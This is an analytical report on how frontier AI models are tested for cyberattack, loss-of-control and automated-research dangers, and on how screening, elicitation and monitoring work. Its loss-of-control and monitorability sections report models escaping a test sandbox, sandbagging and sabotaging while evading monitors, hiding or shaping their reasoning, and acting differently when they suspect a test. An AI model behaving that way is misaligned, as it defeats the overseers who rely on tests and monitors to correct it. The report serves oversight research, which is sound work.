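In one common test, a model searches software for security flaws that researchers have already found. Anthropic's version contains 1,829 published flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. A model's training data may have described some of these flaws, so tests on current software are stronger evidence. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in successive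 searches for flaws in the Firefox browser.

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so other tests measure whether the model can write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. One such test, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks, some of which have no solution. Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of them.

Simulated networks test whether a model can combine the steps of a cyberattack. Starting with limited access, it must explore the network, move between machines and reach a target. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed every simulation the UK AI Security Institute had built. According to gentic.news, these included an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten and a 32-step attack, which the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

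Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true figure could be from about 30 to 80 percent. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. At a 60 percent success rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one success about 94 percent of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

The institute has also revised its estimates of progress quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

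OpenAI acted on results of this kind in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level. When OpenAI released the model 27 days later, it confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

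The result did not prevent the release, but it changed the terms. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and began monitoring all internal use. It also planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first.

Anthropic's highest cyber threshold requires a model to conduct whole operations on its own, develop new methods of attack, and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not meet it. Mowshowitz again asked what result would have changed that decision, and observed that models now score close to the maximum on one of Anthropic's exploit tests.

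Cyber tests come closer to the real harm than tests for the other three dangers, because real attacks also happen on computers. If a model finds an unknown flaw in Firefox during a test, the flaw is real. But Mozilla can use the discovery to fix the browser, so a high score does not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Karnofsky suggests that developers assess a model's value to both before releasing it widely.

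### Loss of control

A model escapes its developer's control only if it is able to and acts on that ability. Testing for loss of control therefore combines dangerous-capability tests with behaviour tests.

Researchers test a model's ability to evade supervision by instructing it to do so. OpenAI asked Astra to deliberately underperform on evaluations and to carry out certain acts of sabotage, while monitoring software read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Astra could underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

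To test behaviour, researchers create a situation in which breaking a rule would help the model finish its task, but they don't tell it to break the rule. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

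The fall is large, but 3.1 percent is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this evaluation awareness makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

Developers can also examine how models behave in ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was therefore less likely to break the rules, but better able to hide it when told to. If a policy had required only one kind of test, the results would have shown either an improvement or a deterioration, but not both.

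In the first half of 2026, METR studied the abilities and behaviour of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

It is hard to say which test result should trigger action. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before a model is used internally, and a bad result can block that use. Anthropic relies on an overall judgment, which its *Risk Report* (2026) supports with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that known misalignment (behaviour or aims the developer did not intend) is likely to do little harm. A test result matters if it undermines one of these claims.

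For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic assessed only what had changed since the previous report. The model's greater abilities weakened some claims, but the company thought the other evidence was still sufficient. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion for now, but he worried that a developer could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time and keep relying on an argument that no longer held.

Tests for small violations have the weakest connection to the harm people fear. Taking a file from outside a sandbox to finish a coding task is very different from resisting shutdown or gathering resources over months. A high rate of small violations is a good reason to fix a model, but a low rate is less reassuring, because a model could behave well in thousands of minor cases and badly in a rare case with much more at stake.

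### Automated AI research

Karnofsky's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. A model could do the work of a leading company's main research teams at about the same cost as people, or AI progress could become dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024, by whatever mechanism. A lab would need to test the model to check for the first and take measurements of the company to check for the second.

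Researchers test a model by giving it long software and research tasks like those engineers do at work, such as training a small model or improving an experiment. The tasks have to be long because much of research is planning and recovering from mistakes. According to METR's evaluation in the system card, Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of Anthropic's internal research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain.

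Analysts measure a company's progress by plotting the test scores of its successive models over time and comparing the slope before and after a certain date. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year after it, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9. Anthropic uses an index that combines many tests, and its threshold is a factor of 2. It estimated the speed-up at 1.88 in the Mythos 5.2 system card, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When its analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a speed-up of 2 or more.

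METR made its own assessment over about eleven weeks from August to October 2026, using Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

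Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and thought the true overall factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

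Staff surveys gave a much higher figure. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly and informally, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

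The dispute over the threshold was about how to treat this uncertainty. Anthropic stated in the system card that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its research progress. Mowshowitz objected that a company cannot rule out a factor of 2 when a third of its estimates are that high or higher. In Anthropic's favour, the index measures progress from every cause, while Anthropic's statement was only about the effect of using the model. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7.

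One day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold earlier, with the models of mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

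### Whether the law should list automated research

Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to test for each listed danger, publish a summary of the results, assess the remaining risk at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review that assessment. The proposal lists automated research "in key domains" because such research could accelerate or amplify the other three dangers.

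The definition of catastrophic risk in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's and does not name automated research. Faster research would therefore count only if it contributed to a single incident of a kind the definition lists.

Under the bill, large developers would send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and licensed assessors would examine internal use at the largest companies. An assessor could therefore treat automated research as a possible route to loss of control. But the bill does not require anyone to measure how much AI is speeding up research.

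Supporters of listing automated AI research argue that faster research makes every other danger arrive sooner. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that each leading company had at most a few hundred top researchers and engineers working on frontier models. A model that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Training methods could then change too quickly for anyone to check whether new models had dangerous aims, and a lead of a few months could become a large military or economic advantage. States would have more reason to steal the model's weights, and companies more reason to neglect safety to stay ahead.

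Some scientists want a firmer limit than a test on AI systems that improve AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a 2024 proposal by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear and recommends four minimum safeguards.

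Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply to METR that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading labs (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Unreleased models were responsible for much of the recent acceleration, so a policy that tests models only at release would have missed them. Faster progress also makes other duties, such as regular reporting, less effective. If progress doubles in speed, a report every six months covers as much change as a yearly report did before.

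The opposing case is that faster research does not injure anyone by itself. If it produces a model that can help make a weapon or evade control, the tests for those dangers should detect that. Faster research could also advance medicine and safety, and Karnofsky accepts that the benefits could be as extreme as the risks. A legal threshold could burden a company for becoming more efficient, even if its models were no more dangerous than a slower rival's.

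Automated research is also hard to measure. In comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that there is no agreed way to evaluate self-improvement, and that the proposal left government to develop one later with the companies it would measure. The institute made the same objection about loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, so the objection doesn't justify leaving out only automated research. But the problem is especially clear for automated research. METR had unusually deep access to one company, yet its range of 1.3 to 3 still extended well below and well above Anthropic's threshold of 2.

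Publishing the evidence may also add to the danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Confidential reports to a government would avoid part of this problem, but the public would have to trust officials and evaluators.

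METR found that risk was low even though the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Opponents can argue that crossing it is therefore weak evidence of present danger, while supporters can reply that a warning has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Supporters still have to say what a developer must do when the warning comes, and Karnofsky's main suggestions, such as security against the strongest spy agencies and a widely accepted plan for detecting rogue behaviour, take a long time to put in place.

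Automated research belongs on the list if the law is meant to inform the government and the public, because companies have information about the pace of research that nobody else can get. It fits poorly in a rule for blocking releases, because the research happens before any release and no particular speed-up corresponds to a known amount of harm. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would serve the first purpose by directing CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their own successors.

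## Using cheap tests to decide when expensive ones are needed

Many new models are too weak to justify thorough tests for all four dangers. Developers can avoid much of this testing by first running a cheap, quick screening test that shows whether a model needs a full test. In a full test, which is expensive, testers try to bring out everything a model can do in one dangerous area. Computation thresholds already work as a crude screen, and test scores allow a finer one.

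### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that a company behind the leading labs can copy and fill in. A company that adopts it treats its model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

1. The model is below a general capability threshold, meaning that it scores less than a set figure on each of several common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
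2. The model is below the "pre-hazard" thresholds, which are set figures on public benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. The model has had no special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences, beyond what is typical for a language model.

If any one of these conditions fails, the company switches to full measures, so a single high score is enough to trigger them. METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but lists scores from 2024 for comparison. It recommends setting the cut-offs below the best results of early 2024 and, for the pre-hazard tests, also well below human experts' scores.

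| Area | Benchmark | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | o1 91.8%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Laboratory protocols | ProtocolQA | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | BioLP-Bench | Human experts 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
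| Finding software flaws | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| AI research (coding) | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The models' ProtocolQA scores use the most common of 32 answers, while their BioLP-Bench scores count a single attempt. A cut-off score therefore means little unless the company also specifies how it runs the test.

The template sets the structure of the screen, but the company fills in the blanks and so decides how strict it is. A law that copied the template would have to let someone else choose the cut-offs, or a developer could set them so high that the full measures never took effect. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), by Pistillo of the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes that standards bodies replace each company's own thresholds with a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability.

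One reason to keep the general tests alongside the hazard tests is that a developer can deliberately lower a model's score on hazardous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a training method that reduced models' scores on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, while largely preserving their other abilities. The lower score does not prove that the dangerous ability is gone. Developers have much less reason to lower scores on general tests of mathematics and programming, because they advertise those results.

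The condition on biological data covers models that the general tests would miss. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index of general ability and still be very capable in its own field. Biology benchmarks can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that some tasks about genetic sequences can be solved from simple statistics such as sequence length, so a high score may show very little. Developers already know what data they used, so the condition takes almost no effort to check. Meeting it shows only that a model needs closer study, and METR notes that biological design tools may need measures beyond those in the template.

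Under the full measures, the company looks for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, and checks that its own model still fails them after a serious effort to elicit the ability, including further training. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which abilities the results rule out. For any ability not ruled out, the company must put safeguards in place or halt development and deployment. METR cautions that this part of the template may not be adequate for labs with the most advanced models.

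Other companies use different comparisons. METR reports that Magic, which builds coding models, chose a trigger of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, just above the 2024 score in the table. If a model exceeds it, Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability tests ready before much further development. The Abu Dhabi company G42 wrote its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* with METR and the nonprofit SaferAI. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised the lack of specific scores that would trigger safeguards.

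### When to test again

A model can become more capable after it passes a test, and its successor may be much stronger. Under METR's template, a company that has crossed the screening thresholds repeats the full tests for any model with at least 4 times more effective compute than the last one it tested in full, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a developer triples the number of operations and makes each one three times as productive, effective compute rises ninefold. The six-month rule is meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

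Whether the six-month rule or the fourfold rule applies first depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in a year to illustrate a baseline rate. At that rate, effective compute takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, to grow fourfold, so the six-month rule applies first. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the fourfold rule applies first, after less than four months.

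Anthropic's rule has become looser. In 2023 the company promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. According to the critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2024 version extended three months to six and promised only to check "routinely" whether a comprehensive test was due. The July 2026 version has no fixed multiple. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The company can apply this judgment to improvements that effective compute does not capture, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when it has broken its promise.

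Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. The EU's code of practice combines lighter tests at set points in a model's life with a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

### What has happened to the 2024 benchmarks

In 2024, models already scored close to the maximum on several of METR's example benchmarks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) limits the company's screening to benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent. Going by METR's comparison scores, that rule would have excluded MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and ProtocolQA from the start.

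Other tests have also become too easy for the best models. METR suggests Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as an alternative cyber test, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that tests of this type may be approaching saturation, where the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

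*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, found that models match or exceed experts on certain tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had already found that most of the models it examined were above its warning line for hazardous biological knowledge. Developers still use older tests, though. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench among its public tests and adds private ones for more dangerous knowledge.

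A saturated benchmark can still show that a weak model is weak, which is all METR's screen requires. But fewer new models are that weak. If the cut-offs stay at early-2024 levels, more models will need the full test each year, until the screen saves nothing. The extra tests cost money but don't make the policy less safe.

Raising the cut-offs as the leading models improve would restore the savings but could let dangerous models skip the expensive tests. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, so a later model could trail the frontier by a wide margin and still be dangerous. G42 avoids this problem by comparing its model with one that evaluators have found to be below the danger threshold. This works only as long as someone keeps identifying models below the threshold and runs them on newer benchmarks.

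### What screening saves and what it misses

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 5 percent of models are dangerous. A screening test costs $50,000, catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest. A full test costs $2 million, catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The $2 million price is plausible, since METR (2024) planned for a budget of a few million dollars for a full evaluation of models' ability to act on their own.

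Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The screening test flags 47.5 of these on average, along with 285 of the 950 safe ones, so about 33 percent of models go on to the full test. The average cost per model is $50,000 + 0.3325 × $2 million = $715,000. The full test then catches 80 percent of the 47.5 flagged dangerous models, which is 38.

| Per 1,000 models | Full test for every model | Screening first |
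|---|---|---|
| Models that take the full test | 1,000 | about 333 |
| Average cost per model | $2 million | $715,000 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Safe models wrongly flagged at the end | about 48 | about 14 |

Screening saves almost $1.3 billion over the 1,000 models but misses two additional dangerous models, a saving of about $640 million per additional miss. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely a missed model is to cause a catastrophe and how large the catastrophe would be.

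A regulator could also spend part of the savings on a better full test. Suppose a $5 million test catches 90 percent of dangerous models. If only the models flagged by the same screen take it, the average cost is about $1.71 million per model, and the share of dangerous models missed falls to 14.5 percent. This is cheaper and safer than giving every model the $2 million test.

The screen's false alarms account for most of the cost. Screening saves money only if it sends fewer than 97.5 percent of models to the $2 million test. If outdated cut-offs caused the screen to flag every model, the average cost would rise to $2.05 million with no improvement in safety.

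Multiplying 0.95 by 0.80 assumes that the two tests' misses are independent, meaning that the full test is equally likely to catch a dangerous model whether or not the screen flagged it. If the full test would also miss every dangerous model that the screen misses, screening adds no misses and the total miss rate stays at 20 percent. If the two tests miss entirely different models, the total is 25 percent. The assumption therefore makes little difference in this example.

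A regulator can try to reduce misses by requiring more full tests and acting if any one of them gives a bad result, but this helps much more when the tests' misses are independent. If each test independently misses 20 percent of dangerous models, two tests would miss 4 percent and three would miss 0.8 percent. Suppose instead that 10 percent of dangerous models underperform on every test and are never caught, perhaps because they recognise tests. If each test still misses 20 percent overall, it must miss one in nine of the other dangerous models. The share missed after *n* tests is then 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)^*n*, which stays above 10 percent however many tests are added.

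| Number of full tests | Missed if tests are independent | Missed if 10% underperform on every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited | approaches 0% | approaches 10% |

However many tests are run, they miss at least 10 percent of dangerous models. The screening test would also miss at least 10 percent, so it could not catch 95 percent of them. A regulator could not tell which column applied from the results of a single test alone.

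Evidence that does not depend on a model's performance, such as its training data and effective compute, can help when the model may be underperforming on purpose, because it cannot hide that evidence by answering badly. METR's template also has developers forecast how much computation a model would need to cross the thresholds. A score far below what the forecast implies would be a reason to investigate further.

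### How far benchmarks duplicate one another

Screening with a few benchmarks makes sense only if they represent the many others a developer could run. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. They used it as each model's capability score and compared how the models ranked on it with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks.

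Models' hazardous knowledge closely followed their general ability. On WMDP, the correlation between the two was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The average correlation between two of the general benchmarks was lower, at 0.68. A developer that knew only a model's general ability could therefore have made a good guess at its hazardous knowledge.

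Behaviour was less closely related to ability, and more capable models tended to behave worse. They were more sycophantic, or inclined to repeat a user's preferred answer (0.67). They also tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text games (0.50), and were somewhat easier to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals (0.28 to 0.43).

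Later work on larger sets of models also finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and attributed 75 percent of the variation to a single factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main component explained about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

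The shares differ partly because the benchmarks and methods differ. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that the main component probably reflects model size to some extent.

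Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it cautions that comparing models released years apart raises these figures, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. The correlations are less informative about models of the same generation, where close decisions about whether to run a full test are most likely to arise.

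The value of a general screen depends on which of Epoch AI's two explanations for the dominant factor is right. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on many tasks, so a model could hardly become excellent at biology without improving at mathematics. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them, so a developer could build a dangerous biology model with mediocre general scores. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one. A cautious policy would therefore keep METR's hazard benchmarks and its check on biological data alongside the general tests.

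### Ability is cheap to screen for, behaviour is not

A short list of tests can cover ability with a few general benchmarks, one or two benchmarks for each danger, and the check on training data. Another general benchmark would mostly duplicate the results of the others. Combining several still helps, because each has its own quirks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a blog post about Epoch AI's research, reports that a combined index was typically better than single benchmarks at predicting the length of the tasks that models can complete.

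There is no similar shortcut for behaviour. In Ren and colleagues' data, ability correlated with sycophancy about as strongly as two ability benchmarks correlate with each other. But the data described the models of 2024, and developers can train a model to behave differently without making it less able. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for instance, Mythos 5.2 broke out far less often than the less capable Mythos 5. Someone relying on the 2024 pattern would have expected it to break out more often.

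A low ability score can justify skipping behaviour tests, because a model too weak to evade supervision or sabotage research could do little damage even if it tried. METR's screen contains no behaviour tests. If a model is too capable to pass the screen, its developer has to test behaviour directly and repeat the tests for each new version. Rarer behaviours take more trials to detect. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, and the developer would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

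## How much a passed test proves

One success in a test proves that a model has the ability being tested. A model that writes a working exploit has shown it can, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or different tools.

Safety policies mostly depend on this weaker kind of proof. A model passes a dangerous-capability test by failing at the dangerous task, so a developer that wants to release the model has to argue from its failures that it is safe. If the argument is wrong, the test has given a false clearance by marking a dangerous model as safe. In the earlier screening example, 5 percent of models were dangerous and a full test caught 80 percent of them, so a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Real testers cannot calculate this figure because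 they do not know what share of dangerous models their tests catch.

### Elicitation and the safety margin

Testers need to try to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation, because users will try to do the same after release, with more time and in far greater numbers. Testers can't try everything, so they also need a safety margin between the model's score and the capability threshold.

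Suppose a test's threshold is 60 points and a model scores 40. Its developer thinks better prompts and tools could add up to 10 points, and that improvements before the next test could add another 8. The model might then reach 58, which is still below the threshold, so the developer can clear the model. If the model had scored 45, it might reach 63, and the developer could not clear it even though 45 is well below 60. Both allowances are guesses, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low.

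Elicitation can greatly affect a test result, partly because models sometimes refuse the task. In a test reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, even though AISI used a version without safeguards. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI left those runs out when it calculated the success rate. If a model refuses in 64 percent of runs and succeeds in half of the rest, its success rate is 50 percent when testers leave out the refusals and 18 percent when they count them as failures.

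Developers sometimes admit that their elicitation was too weak. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test of whether that model could undermine oversight. Anthropic had elicited the ability so poorly that it lost confidence in the result, and it had no other test to use instead. Mowshowitz would have assumed from then on that future models had the ability. That assumption is a cautious default for regulators too, since otherwise a developer could benefit from testing badly.

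Smaller choices also affect the score. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on designing safety tests, which Ryan summarised in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answers. A test that uses only single prompts can also miss a model that handles the first message well but gives harmful help by the fifth, after the user has gradually pushed further.

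### Tests that have become too easy

When a strong model gets the top score on a test, the score shows almost nothing about what the model cannot do. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's cyberattack simulations, so the results don't show how much harder an attack it could have carried out.

Anthropic ran into this problem with automated research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer measured improvements in the models, according to a news report carried by the investment site Webull. The rating stayed at "low", though the company had to rely more on less concrete evidence.

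Harder tests solve the problem only for a while. If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a new test with room for an eightfold improvement lasts about 14 months. A law that names a particular test therefore needs to give someone the authority to replace that test.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most for behaviour tests, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. It can also affect ability tests if the model deliberately underperforms.

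OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of runs of one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real work with the coding agent Codex. The models could evidently tell that test apart from ordinary work much of the time.

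A large test provides less useful evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. If a model expresses this suspicion in 83.7 percent of 1,000 runs, 163 runs remain. If it breaks no rules in those 163, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it breaks rules in fewer than about 1.8 percent of runs where it expresses no suspicion. With 1,000 such runs and no broken rules, the limit would be about 0.3 percent.

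Even this is optimistic, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the older model was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

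Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its simulation of staff work in Codex. They can also publish how often the model suspected a test alongside the result, because a low rate of bad behaviour is much stronger evidence if the model was rarely suspicious.

### Tests that rely on visible reasoning

To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, developers often read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic used an AI grader to look for deliberate underperformance and refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company assumed only that a model was unlikely to hold back repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. He expected this assumption to fail in the cases where it mattered most.

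AISI's findings from December 2026 weaken the assumption. The institute studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might become harder. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

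In one measurement, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. Deciding to give a wrong answer in a test probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model could do it without leaving any written trace.

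Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study from early 2026 in which researchers asked 13 models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, such as by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra later succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

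These results are limited because the models were following instructions to change their reasoning, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do so unprompted in real use. The models also struggled to consistently leave something out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models evade some automated monitors more often than earlier models did.

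Letting a monitor read a model's reasoning can make the monitor worse at catching violations. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51 percent. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would have missed from actions alone.

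Developers can weaken this evidence during training. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. A model that gets better grades for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it is about to do.

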